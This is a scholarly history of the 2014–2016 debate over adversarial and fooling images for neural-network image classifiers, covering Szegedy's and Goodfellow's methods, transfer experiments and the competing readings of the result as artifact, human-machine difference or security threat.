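# The reception of the first adversarial images as curiosity, flaw or security threat, 2014–2016

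## The first adversarial images and three ways of reading them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In the first papers, the input was a photograph or a scanned handwritten digit, and a person could hardly see the alteration. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, December 2013) introduced the term and reported that such an image could be made from every sample tried, for every network studied. Over the next three years, some readers took this result for an accident of the method that produced the images. Others took it as proof that neural networks do not recognise objects as people do, and a third group saw a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

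### Image classifiers and what people expected of them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list. The program receives the picture as a long row of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. The classifiers in this history are mostly deep neural networks, which process these numbers in layers of simple calculations, each layer working on the output of the one before. The last layer gives every label a score, and people usually read the top score as the network's confidence.

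Training sets the millions of weights inside such a network, using pictures that people have labelled. The training program repeatedly uses a method called backpropagation to compute how the network's error on those pictures depends on each weight, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

Testing uses pictures that played no part in training. The standard test of the period was an annual contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. Its organisers released labelled training pictures and test pictures whose labels they withheld, and a server scored the labels that entrants sent in (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The network that changed the field, now known as AlexNet, won in 2012. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton,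 2017), a reprint of their 2012 paper, reports that it had 60 million weights and was trained on 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. For 15.3% of the test pictures, the right label was missing from the network's five best guesses, against 26.2% for the runner-up. By 2014 the winning figure was down to 6.7%, close to the roughly 5% that *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives for a trained human.

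A network that does this well on new pictures has presumably learned something general about what objects look like, and a general rule should not break when pixel values change slightly. Szegedy and colleagues spelled out the assumption that every image very close to a correctly classified one should get the same label, because an imperceptibly small change does not normally alter what a picture shows. Theorists then took good behaviour close to the training pictures for granted. They were arguing over whether a deep network could also handle the harder case of images far from its training pictures, such as a familiar object from a new viewpoint.

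AlexNet was also trained to give the same answer under many harmless changes to a picture. Krizhevsky and colleagues multiplied its training set by 2,048 by cutting shifted and mirrored patches out of each picture, and they randomly varied the colours, always keeping the original label.

### The search for the smallest change

According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field by two security researchers, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to learn which visual features a network responds to, not to attack it. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make the network switch labels. They expected to see the background shift or the object take on a new shape, but the altered image looked almost exactly like the original.

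They wrote the search as a problem in optimisation:

> minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here x is the original picture, a list of m pixel values between 0 and 1, f is the classifier, and l is a wrong label chosen in advance. The unknown is the perturbation r, a list of m numbers, one to add to each pixel value. ‖r‖₂ is the length of r, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so minimising it means altering the picture as little as possible overall. The condition f(x + r) = l requires the classifier to give the chosen label, and the last condition keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a picture.

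Solving this exactly is hard for a deep network. The team gave a standard optimisation routine, L-BFGS, an easier problem in its place:

> minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss is large when the network gives label l a low score and small when it gives l a high one. The routine balances this loss against the size of the change, and the constant c sets their relative weight. The team searched for a value of c at which the network gave the altered picture the label l. With a deep network, the routine can settle on a change that is small but not the smallest possible, so the distortions in the paper are upper limits on the minimum change needed.

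The search uses backpropagation to find the direction of each step. In training, backpropagation calculates how the error depends on each weight. The same method can calculate how the error depends on each pixel, which lets the search push the picture toward the wrong label while the weights stay fixed. Because this requires access to the weights, security researchers call it a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker can inspect the model's internal parameters.

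The team printed a panel of photographs that AlexNet had labelled correctly, each beside its altered copy. AlexNet labelled every altered copy "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The panel also shows the perturbations, magnified ten times to make them visible, and according to the caption the examples were chosen strictly at random. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065. This measure is roughly the typical change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, so the average was less than two steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary digital image. The team used the same search to alter images of cars so that a car detector no longer recognised them. They had built the detector on a much larger network, trained on about ten million images from YouTube.

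The handwritten digits, from a standard collection of grey 28-by-28-pixel images called MNIST, allowed a comparison with random damage. One network, with two hidden layers of 200 units, misread only 1.54% of ordinary test digits but every digit that the team had altered against it, at a distortion of about 0.06. The team also added Gaussian noise, a random speckle, with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as strong. A person can hardly read the resulting images, yet 51% were still classified correctly, where guessing would give 10%. According to the fuller tables of Szegedy and colleagues, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, still stronger than the chosen change, caused the same network no errors on its training digits. The errors evidently depended far more on the pattern of the change than on its size.

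The evidence for the two demonstrations is uneven. The digit experiments were carefully controlled but used small, simple networks. For AlexNet, the network people cared about, the team had a panel of pictures, one average and what it called "first qualitative experiments".

### Fooling images

A year later a second kind of odd image appeared, which is easily confused with the first. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, first posted in December 2014, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) used a program to evolve images from scratch rather than from a photograph. The program altered images at random, showed each to a network, and kept any that scored higher for some label than the best image so far for that label. The results were mostly meaningless patterns or static that the network labelled with great confidence. Patterned images evolved against a copy of AlexNet reached a median confidence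 of 88% across the 1,000 categories. Static images reached a median of about 22% after four times as many rounds, but for 45 categories the program found static images that scored 99% or more.

Nguyen and colleagues called these fooling images, meaning images that a network confidently labels although they mean nothing to a person. Their abstract gives an example of each kind of image: an altered photograph of a lion that a network labels "library", and white-noise static that a network labels "lion". The network gave the photograph its correct label before the change. No label on the list is correct for the static, so the error is giving one with confidence.

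A diagram in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* places an adversarial example right beside a real picture, just across the boundary where the label changes. It places a fooling image deep inside the region for a label, far from any real picture.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used an older name, "rubbish class" examples, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and found that making them takes no clever search. They fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a digit classifier, and for 98% of them it gave some digit a probability above one half. Adversarial examples are harder to make this way, because random noise of modest size rarely changes the label the classifier gives a real digit. A finding about one kind of image therefore may not apply to the other.

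### The three readings

The artifact reading is the view that adversarial examples are products of the search procedure or of one network's quirks, and matter little outside the laboratory. This was a sensible first guess because training starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same pictures end up with different weights. Szegedy and colleagues thought it natural to expect the exact perturbation to be "a random artifact of the normal variability" between training runs. If it were, an altered picture should stop working once someone shows it to a different network, takes the average answer of several networks, or prints and rephotographs it. The reading would be much less plausible if quite different search methods found such pictures as easily, and if a picture made for one network also misled others with different designs and training data. Researchers call this effect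 on other networks transfer, and the 2013 paper already reported a degree of it.

On the human-difference reading, adversarial examples show that networks do not see or understand images as people do. The 2013 paper contains no test on human viewers, although its ostrich panel seems to settle the matter. Its claim about what people can see rests on the team's judgement and the reader's eyes. The wording of that claim differs slightly between versions, with "hardly perceptible" in one abstract and "imperceptible" in the abstract on Szegedy and colleagues' page at Google. A proper test would show people and networks the same images under comparable conditions. The reading would be stronger if people still answered correctly where networks fail, and weaker if people with only a glimpse of the image made the same mistakes or if people could guess which wrong label a network will choose.

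On the security reading, adversarial examples are a weakness that an attacker could exploit in a working system. This reading needs more evidence than the others, because there has to be an attacker with something to gain and a way in. Security researchers write down such assumptions as a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The 2013 search assumes an attacker who knows all the weights and can edit the image file directly. Attacks that succeed with less knowledge or access therefore give the security reading more support. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs to the model and see its answers. A physical-world attack reaches the model through a camera or microphone. Records of real attackers using the method would be stronger evidence still. The case weakens if attacks fail without the weights, or if criminals have easier ways to achieve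 the same thing.

Szegedy's search for the smallest possible change also does little to show what an attacker would do. Biggio and Roli point out that a minimal change measures how sensitive a network is, whereas a real attacker would rather make the wrong answer as confident as possible within the limits of the situation. The near-invisibility that made the images famous matters more to the reading that concerns differences between networks and humans than to the security reading.

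Security researchers had studied how to evade spam filters since 2004, when they showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a message past a filter and leave it readable. In 2013, the year of the ostrich images, Biggio, Corona and colleagues extended such attacks to neural networks in a conference paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (reposted 2017).

The human-difference reading is compatible with either of the others, but the artifact and security readings are in tension, and their disagreement centers on transfer. If altered images that fool one network also fool another, an attacker can build them on his own model without the target's weights.

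### Main events, December 2013 to the end of 2016

- December 2013: Szegedy and colleagues post their paper, which they present in 2014 at the International Conference on Learning Representations.
- December 2014: Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy publish the fast gradient sign method, which replaces the slow search with a single step. It moves every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the model's error.
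- December 2014: Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune post their fooling images, and present them in 2015 at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition.
- February 2016: Nicolas Papernot and colleagues report a black-box attack on an image classifier that a company hosts online. They build the images on a substitute model, one that they have trained to imitate the target.
- July 2016: Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio print adversarial images on paper, photograph them with a phone, and find that a classifier still mislabels many of them.
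- October 2016: Mahmood Sharif and colleagues present printed spectacle frames that make face-recognition software misidentify the wearer.

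## What researchers wrote about the result, 2013–2015

Szegedy and colleagues mention no attacker in the paper that introduced the term "adversarial example," although the term suggests one. They present the altered pictures as one of two "counter-intuitive properties" of neural networks. The other is that a random mixture of a network's inner units responds to groups of pictures that look as meaningful to a person as the groups a single unit responds to. Both findings concern how networks represent what they have learned, and much of the early commentary was about that too. Writers who did mention an attacker usually spent only a few sentences on it.

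### Blind spots near every picture

Szegedy and colleagues called the places where a network fails "blind spots", and had trouble reconciling them with the network's good test results. They suggested a comparison with the rational numbers, which can be written as fractions. Every stretch of the number line, however small, contains rational numbers, but a number drawn at random from the line has no chance of being one. Adversarial examples might likewise lie beside virtually every test picture yet be so improbable that a test set hardly ever contains one. The team offered this only as a possible explanation, and said they did not know how often such images occur.

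The comparison is reassuring only if pictures reach the network by chance, because blind spots are then too unlikely to do harm. Blind spots lie next to every picture, so their rarity does not hinder someone who searches for them.

Bi (2014), then a master's student at New York University, responded to the argument that adversarial images are rare in *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?*, an article for the data-science site KDnuggets. Bi replied that "rare" does not mean never, and asked readers to imagine such blind spots in criminal detection, security devices or banking systems. Although Bi was worried about security, the argument was still about bad luck, in which a rare picture eventually turns up at the wrong moment.

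Szegedy and colleagues saw a use for the images as training material. Computer-vision researchers already used hard-negative mining, which finds the training pictures a model gets wrong and retrains it with more emphasis on them. The search for adversarial examples can generate such hard cases as needed. The team trained a small digit classifier, with two hidden layers of 100 units, while continually mixing new adversarial examples into its training set. Its test error was below 1.2%. A network of the same size reached 1.6% with an ordinary penalty on large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

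On the test set of 10,000 digits, the network classified about forty more digits correctly than the ordinary network and about ten more than the one trained with dropout. The team called this evidence preliminary. The network improved only when the team made adversarial versions of each layer's output, and the versions made for the higher layers seemed to help more than altered pictures did. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether training on altered pictures alone would have helped.

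The team also looked for a cause inside AlexNet by calculating an upper limit on how much each layer can magnify a change in its input. The limits ranged from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and their product across all eight layers is roughly 790,000. The team noted that high limits do not prove that adversarial examples exist, because real pictures may never come near them. Low limits would rule such examples out, so the team proposed a training penalty to keep the limits low.

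### A Potemkin village

A year later Goodfellow and colleagues, Szegedy among them, judged the networks more harshly. They wrote that even classifiers with excellent test scores had not learned the concepts that determine the right label. They compared the classifiers to a "Potemkin village" that works on naturally occurring data but fails on inputs that would rarely occur. The failure particularly disappointed them because many vision researchers were using distances between a network's internal representations to measure how alike two pictures look to a person. An adversarial example and its original look the same to a person, but the network represents them as different kinds of thing. This comes close to reading the result as a difference between human and machine vision, although the team tested no people.

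Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy argued in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) that the networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If each of n input values shifts by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Tiny shifts can therefore have a large total effect when there are many input values, and AlexNet takes in about 150,000 per picture. A deep network is not linear, but its designers choose parts that behave almost linearly because such parts are easy to train.

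On this account, any large enough step in roughly the right direction should cause an error, so adversarial examples should fill broad regions instead of the isolated points suggested by the comparison with the rational numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a picture step by step along one such direction and found unbroken stretches where the network gave wrong answers. On their account, adversarial examples also transfer between networks because networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so the same directions mislead them.

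In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy objected to critics who treated the result as a flaw specific to deep networks, since simple linear classifiers have it too. A linear classifier cannot keep its answer constant around each training picture and still tell the categories apart. A deep network with enough units can do so in principle, although ordinary training does not make it do so. They therefore saw knowing about the flaw as "an opportunity to fix it".

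The fast gradient sign method made it practical to train on adversarial images because it was much faster than the older search for them. The team trained a digit network on a mix of ordinary and adversarial images, continually remaking the adversarial ones to work against the network's current weights. Test error on ordinary digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer misclassified digits. A larger network averaged 0.782% over five runs. This was the best result reported for that version of the task, though the team said it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79%.

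The effect on adversarial digits was far greater. A network of this kind misread 89.4% of the digits altered by the fast method without the special training, and 17.9% with it. Each pixel could change by a quarter of the range from black to white, so a person could see the alteration but still read the digit. The specially trained network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was high, at 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size gave almost no protection, and networks trained that way misread between 86% and 91% of the altered digits.

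The adversary in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is part of the mathematics. Training can be described as a game in which the adversary alters the images to raise the error and the other side adjusts the weights to lower it. The adversary is not trying to get past a filter or a camera, and Goodfellow and colleagues stress the benefit of better accuracy on ordinary images. In their closing discussion, they also allow for a gloomier conclusion, that the model families in use are "intrinsically flawed" because researchers had chosen them for ease of training.

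### Fooling images and their critics

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, who revised *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* until April 2015, had hoped that their evolutionary program would produce recognisable pictures of each category, not nonsense. They had some reason to hope so, because people had already bred recognisable objects on a website called Picbreeder by repeatedly choosing the pictures they liked, and one half of the study used the same drawing method. That method builds an image from mathematical functions of each pixel's position, which tends to give symmetry and repetition.

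When a network chose the pictures instead of people, they usually kept only fragments of the object. The "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" has red stitching on a white background. Many of the images repeat one element. Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the copies by hand and found that the network's confidence often dropped slightly. They inferred that networks tend to learn small and middle-sized features and make little use of an object's overall structure. This inference makes the human-difference reading more specific than the ostrich panel did, because it identifies something that people use and networks may neglect. However, the inference rests on a modest drop in confidence for a selection of images, and the claim that people would not recognise the pictures without being told the label is the team's own judgement.

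Their leading explanation was that the networks were discriminative models, the kind in common use, which only learn boundaries between categories. In a space with a dimension for every pixel value, the region on one side of a boundary can be vastly larger than the part that real pictures occupy, and an image deep inside that region can score very high. A generative model would also estimate how probable the image itself is, and could be less confident in its answer for an improbable one. The team did not test this idea because nobody could then build a generative model that worked well on pictures as large and varied as ImageNet's. Goodfellow and colleagues did test a generative model on digits, and adversarial alterations misled it 97.5% of the time. They concluded that being generative is not enough by itself, though another type of generative model might still resist.

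Nguyen and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by putting the fooling images in a category of their own and retraining the network. This failed on handwritten digits. After fifteen rounds of retraining, the evolutionary algorithm still produced new nonsense images that the network labelled with a median confidence of 99.15%. On ImageNet, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7% after one round. However, the retrained network also assigned 45 of 70 pictures from Picbreeder to the fooling category, although people had bred those pictures to be recognisable. It had apparently learned to detect how the images were drawn, which would explain much of its improvement.

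The study's discussion section describes deliberate misuse. Someone might get past face or voice recognition by presenting white noise, and bystanders might not realise it was an attack. A background pattern that visitors to a web page ignore might lead a search engine to file the page under the wrong topic. The team also mentions driverless cars and the possibility of "costly exploits". It tested none of these scenarios. Its program also needed the network's confidence scores for a very large number of candidate images, and a camera at a door would not normally give these out.

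Goodfellow and colleagues replied in an appendix before the end of December 2014. They thought the clever search was perhaps needed only for ImageNet, and argued that shallow models fail as well. A linear digit classifier failed their random-noise test on 59.8% of the images, with an average confidence of 70.8% on those mistakes. The one model that made no such mistakes was a radial basis function network, which is confident only about inputs close to a stored pattern. However, such networks generalise poorly to new pictures.

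In their reply, Goodfellow and colleagues argue convincingly that depth is not the cause. Their claim that fooling images are easy to find is weaker, because they tested small digits and the small colour pictures in the CIFAR-10 collection. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, Nguyen and colleagues had to work much harder to get confident answers for static. The labels in the reply's noise tests were also uneven. One digit network labelled 45.3% of the noise images that misled it as fives and none as eights, whereas Nguyen and colleagues wanted an image for each category. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that producing an image for a chosen category is harder, and offered a fast method that succeeded on CIFAR-10 in about three attempts out of four. Nguyen and colleagues cited this work in support of their own explanation in the April 2015 version of their fooling-image paper,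 so by then the two groups disagreed mainly about emphasis.

The problem was older than either paper. Goodfellow and colleagues credit a 1998 paper by Yann LeCun and others with the traditional remedy, an extra output for "rubbish" inputs that belong to none of the classes. Nguyen and colleagues tried a version of this when they added an extra category.

In slides from 2015, Goodfellow presented the problem as an obstacle to designing things by optimisation. An engineer might use a model to predict how well designs will work, then search for the one with the highest predicted score. If the model gives high scores to some worthless designs, the search is likely to return one of those. This is roughly what happened to Nguyen and colleagues, who searched for the image that a classifier would score highest as a starfish and got wavy stripes. The problem affects the engineer who built the model,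 even without an attacker.

Clune presented the work on fooling images in December 2014 at the conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS) in Montreal, a leading annual meeting of the field. In an interview that Wired published and Slate reprinted as *State-of-the-Art Artificial Intelligence Can’t Tell What’s in These Simple Pictures* (2015), he sorted other researchers' reactions into two groups. The older and more experienced researchers found the results perfectly understandable, even if some of them might have predicted otherwise. The others, who had perhaps spent less time thinking about how the networks work, were surprised that such powerful programs could be so plainly wrong. Clune saw a generational shift, since many newcomers were using ready-made networks and had never built one.

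This is one presenter's impression of conversations about his own paper, and he gave no numbers. It is consistent with written comments from several people with a background in statistics or mathematics, who said they had expected something of the sort. In the same interview, Clune said that face recognition uses the same technology and is "susceptible to the exact same problem". His experiments, on digits and ImageNet categories, could not support a claim that broad.

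### Whether the network had done anything wrong

A month before the conference, Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, presented the 2013 paper to a reading group there. Shalizi's *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* went online only in August 2019, so they can have had little influence on the debate at the time. But they are a useful record of how a group of statisticians received the result before the press took it up.

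Shalizi's central argument is that training rewards a network only for good answers on pictures from the training source. Even ten million pictures leave wide gaps around each one in a space with so many dimensions, and nothing in the procedure rewards the network for steady answers inside those gaps. In his words, "the network is doing exactly what it's designed to do". The argument explains well how high test scores and blind spots can exist together, because test pictures come from the same source as training pictures and leave the same gaps.

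Shalizi's argument explains transfer less well. If training placed no constraint on the gaps, one would expect two separately trained networks to fill them differently, but Szegedy and colleagues had already found that networks share some of their mistakes. Something must lead networks to fill the gaps in similar ways, and one candidate is the similar weights that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a month later. Shalizi's argument also has no bearing on how much harm the blind spots could do. He blames the people who chose the training goal rather than the network, but a system that follows a poor specification can still be open to abuse.

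A group at MIT took a related position years later in a paper titled "Adversarial examples are not bugs, they are features". Replying to comments on it in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) refer to "useful non-robust features". These are patterns in a picture that help a classifier find the right label but that a small change can reverse.

Shalizi also asked what adversarial examples would look like for other kinds of classifier, and proposed trying a support vector machine, a well-understood method from the 1990s. David Choi, a member of the audience, wondered whether the effect was generic in very high dimensions, where most of the volume of any region lies close to its surface, so most points are near some boundary. Choi's idea resembles the argument that Goodfellow and colleagues published in December, but it starts from geometry and does not depend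 on linearity. Shalizi was unpersuaded by the layer-by-layer limits on magnification, because they apply to the most a network could magnify a change anywhere, and the puzzle was what it does close to particular pictures.

He also doubted that training on adversarial examples would fix the problem, since it might only move the network's blind spots. The fifteen rounds of retraining on digits by Nguyen and colleagues support this suspicion for fooling images. For altered digits the evidence was mixed. The fall in error rate from 89.4% to 17.9% shows real progress against one quick method of attack, but it doesn't measure resistance to slower, more thorough ones.

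After reading the fooling-image paper, Shalizi concluded that the boundaries people draw between categories are "nothing at all like" those of a deep network. He reasoned that a change people cannot see makes a huge difference to a network, while a change they find enormous can leave its answer the same. He also thought it possible that any method with a high-dimensional feature space is open to "similar attacks", but he did not describe anyone who would carry them out.

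The plainest statement of the artifact reading is a blog post, Mirror Image's *Some thoughts about deep learning criticism*, dated 14 December 2014. The blogger argues that neither the altered photographs nor the fooling images affect the practical performance of convolutional networks such as AlexNet. Pictures from a real camera occupy a small part of the space of all possible images, and no one should be surprised when a classifier gives a nonsensical label to a fooling image outside it. The altered photographs lie close to that part, but the blogger argues that the need for a step-by-step search to find them suggests they are almost infinitely rare, and that a network in normal use would make ordinary mistakes far more often.

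Goodfellow and colleagues undercut the inference from the search in the same month, when they showed that a single step is enough to produce such an image and that the wrong answers fill broad regions. The wider point still holds, because even the researchers who took the problem most seriously agreed that such images hardly ever occur naturally. But it applies only to a network whose users are not trying to fool it.

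The post also contains an argument that weakens its own conclusion. If each of n pixels has a small chance ε of lying so close to a boundary that a slight change would tip the label, and the pixels are roughly independent, the chance that a picture has no such pixel is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε of one in a thousand and 10,000 pixels, that is about one in 22,000. The blogger took this as proof that high dimension is to blame and that deep networks have no special defect. It also means that almost every picture has at least one such pixel, which is all someone would need to cause an error.

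Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three researchers behind AlexNet, drew a different lesson and blamed the current design of networks. His remarks on the 2013 paper are recorded second-hand in KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014), a summary of a question-and-answer session on Reddit. According to this summary, he said that his own alternative, capsules, might not be fooled as easily. Capsules are groups of artificial neurons that would represent an object's position, orientation and scale and would look for sharp agreement among many predictions at once. In answers collected in *Geoffrey Hinton AMA* (2016), he calls this kind of computation "much more robust to noise" and describes pooling, a standard step that can discard exact information about where a feature lies, as "a big mistake". But he had not published the capsule theory because he had not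 yet got it to work to his satisfaction, so his remark was a hope. By 2019 members of his Toronto team were working on adversarial examples, according to Synced's *Google Brain’s Nicholas Frosst on Adversarial Examples and Emotional Responses* (2019).

### Whether deep learning was special, and what an attacker would need

In early 2015 Zachary Lipton, a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, wrote an article for KDnuggets to counter what he considered a wave of sensational coverage. Its title, *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws*, is a reply to Bi's. Lipton (2015) argued that the findings shock only people who expect networks to think like humans. He described the finding about mixtures of units as the main result of the 2013 paper, and the altered images as its second and more widely covered claim.

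His main argument was that nearly all machine learning has the same weakness. If a classifier adds up thousands of weighted features, an adversary can change its answer by pushing one feature to an extreme value, and a person who looks at only a few of the features may not notice. In a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, one altered answer can send a case down the wrong branch. Fooling images surprised him even less. Recognisable pictures make up a tiny share of all possible images, so a search that only has to avoid them can range over almost all the possibilities.

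These examples show that other methods also make mistakes when their inputs are manipulated, but the manipulation is cruder. It pushes one feature to an extreme, whereas the photographs of 2013 had changed very little anywhere. Lipton acknowledged the difference when he noted that pixel values, unlike many other features, can vary only within a fixed range.

In *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* (2015), Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, trained a purely linear classifier rather than a deep network. He used 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The classifier had one weight for each combination of input value and category, 12.3 million in all. To make it label a picture "goldfish", he added a small fraction of the goldfish weights to the picture. The changes were small, and with some settings practically invisible, but the classifier gave the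 wrong label with full confidence.

Karpathy explained the arithmetic with ten input values and ten weights, each weight either 1 or −1. The original values gave a score of −3, which the model converts into a probability of 5% for the category. He then moved every value by 0.5, up where the weight was positive and down where it was negative. Each move added 0.5 to the score, so the ten moves together raised it from −3 to 2 and the probability to 88%. With thousands of input values, much smaller changes to each one can have the same effect.

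Karpathy argued that the results are not a "flaw" in deep learning and that its linear parts cause them. He thought deep learning offered the best hope of a fix, because designers can build in more complicated functions. The experiment only partly supports him. His classifier ranked the right label first for only about 3% of unaltered pictures, and he admitted that its adversarial examples have less impact than those made with a good network. They show that a linear model is enough to produce the effect, but not that linearity produces it in deep networks. The tests by Goodfellow and colleagues address that question.

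Karpathy found that classifiers with smoother weights were harder to mislead but less accurate, which matches the tension Goodfellow and colleagues described between models that train easily and models that resist altered inputs. He overstated the evidence when he wrote that adding fooling images as a background category does not mitigate the problem. This was true of the digit networks, but on ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues had seen a large drop in confidence in fooling images, though with the side effect on recognisable pictures.

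If linear classifiers and decision trees share the weakness, then so do many systems that companies were already running in 2015, including systems that people had a motive to cheat. This makes the universality argument a reason to worry more, though it appeals to defenders of deep learning because it answers the charge that their method is uniquely bad. Radial basis function networks are a partial exception because they lose confidence when they err, but few people used them in practice.

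Lipton's second argument concerned security. He thought the adversarial case was "definitely worth thinking about", but argued that optimising an image against a model requires access to the model. A spammer can test which messages Google's filter stops, but is unlikely to get hold of the filter itself. Similarly, he wrote, anyone who wants to mislead face-detection software would need the underlying network to alter the picture precisely.

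Lipton's description of how researchers had made the images so far was fair, but it left out transfer, which Szegedy and colleagues had reported in their abstract. The methods and training pictures for building a similar model were also public. His argument would still hold if transfer turned out to be too weak to rely on, and in 2015 the published figures on transfer came mostly from small networks trained on digits.

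Karpathy had considered transfer, describing in one sentence an adversary who makes a fooling image at home and uploads it to an online service, where it might mislead the service's model and, for instance, get past a filter for indecent pictures. He also thought an attacker who can read the scores for each category could manage without a similar model, by nudging the pixels and using the changes in the scores to estimate the direction in which to alter the image. He thought classifiers that offer no such direction to compute, such as large collections of decision trees, would also be vulnerable, though he had seen nobody confirm it.

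Goodfellow gave the fullest answer to Lipton. He and Yoshua Bengio, his former doctoral supervisor, had both commented on Lipton's article, and the editor of KDnuggets asked Goodfellow to expand his comments into an article. Bengio had known about Szegedy's finding since at least 2012, about a year before the paper appeared. Goodfellow (2018), in slides for a later talk, mentions that his earliest written record of the finding is an e-mail Bengio sent that year.

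*Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, 2015) lists eight myths and corrects each one. To the argument that attackers need access to the target model, Goodfellow answers that adversarial examples transfer between models, so attackers can work on a model of their own. This refutes the claim that access is necessary, but that such attacks would work in practice was still a prediction, based on laboratory networks that one team had trained for the same task, often on parts of the same data. The list includes no test against a closed model built by someone else.

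In response to the claim that adversarial examples do not matter because they do not occur in practice, Goodfellow agrees that they are very unlikely to occur naturally but gives two reasons to care about them. Training on them lowers the error on ordinary test images, and an adversary, such as a spammer trying to get past a filter, can create them. The first reason is weak, because the training had so far led to only a few more digits in ten thousand being classified correctly. The second is stronger, because an adversary can create the images however rarely they occur naturally.

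In a later entry, Goodfellow returns to the example of the spammer. He rejects the idea that a system might refuse to process suspicious inputs, because an attacker would still profit from images that the system declines to classify. This is the only place in the early commentary where a writer judges a defence by the attacker's aims, as security researchers usually do. Goodfellow also reports that several standard remedies had failed, including averaging the answers of several models and classifying several views of the same picture.

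Some entries in Goodfellow's list of myths are less careful. To refute the idea that adversarial examples occur only in small pockets, he reports that one network labelled about 70% of random-noise samples as horses. But the myth concerns slightly altered pictures rather than noise, and the relevant evidence is the 2014 paper's finding that adversarial examples occur in unbroken stretches. In another entry he argues, without an experiment, that people do not make the same kind of mistakes, because if they did, such images would work on them as optical illusions.

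The article opens with a photograph of a panda that a neural network labels a "gibbon" after a tiny change. Goodfellow explains in the caption that the change applies to the 32-bit numbers that enter the network and is too small to alter the 8-bit values of the published image. Saving the altered panda as an ordinary image file would therefore erase the change, and an online service given that file would receive the original photograph.

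## Laboratory tests of whether the effect was an artifact

The view that adversarial examples are a laboratory artifact involves three claims that experiments can test. The first is that an adversarial example works only on the network it was made for. The second is that such examples are isolated points that only a guided search can reach. The third is that ordinary handling of a picture, such as cropping or compressing it, removes the effect. For example, saving an altered photograph of a panda as an ordinary file might restore the original image.

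### Transfer from one network to another

Szegedy and colleagues used handwritten digits to test whether the effect was specific to a single network. They trained six classifiers on the same MNIST digits, altered the digits until one classifier misread all of them, and showed the altered digits to the other five. Two of the six were networks with two hidden layers, which made no errors on the unaltered digits, so any errors on the altered ones came from the alteration. Digits altered against the network with 200 units per layer misled the network with 100 units per layer 20.3% of the time, and digits altered against the smaller network misled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Random noise stronger than the alterations caused no errors in either network.

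A linear classifier with a very heavy penalty on large weights misread 21.1% of the digits altered against the 100-unit network, but this shows little about the effect of the alterations because it also misread 21.2% of the unaltered digits. The most resistant classifier, which used features learned by an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its own input), misread between 2% and 2.7% of the digits altered against the two-layer networks.

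These classifiers had all learned from the same digits, so they might have picked up the same quirks. To test this, the team split the 60,000 training digits in half and trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C had the same design, and B had larger layers. The team then altered test digits to fool each network and tested all three networks on them. Each network misread about 2% of the unaltered test digits.

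| Test digits | Errors of A | Errors of B | Errors of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Smallest change that fools B | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Smallest change that fools C | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Change for A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Change for B, enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Change for C, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
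| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Transfer between networks trained on different halves of the data was weak when the changes were smallest. Digits altered against A misled C only 5.9% of the time, and those altered against B 5.1%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar strength. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged each perturbation from a strength of about 0.06 to 0.1, without changing its pattern, C misread 43% of the digits altered against A and 22% of those altered against B, while noise of the same strength had almost no effect. They wrote that a "relatively large fraction" of examples transfers to a network with different training data, which fits the enlarged changes much better than the smallest ones, for which it is generous.

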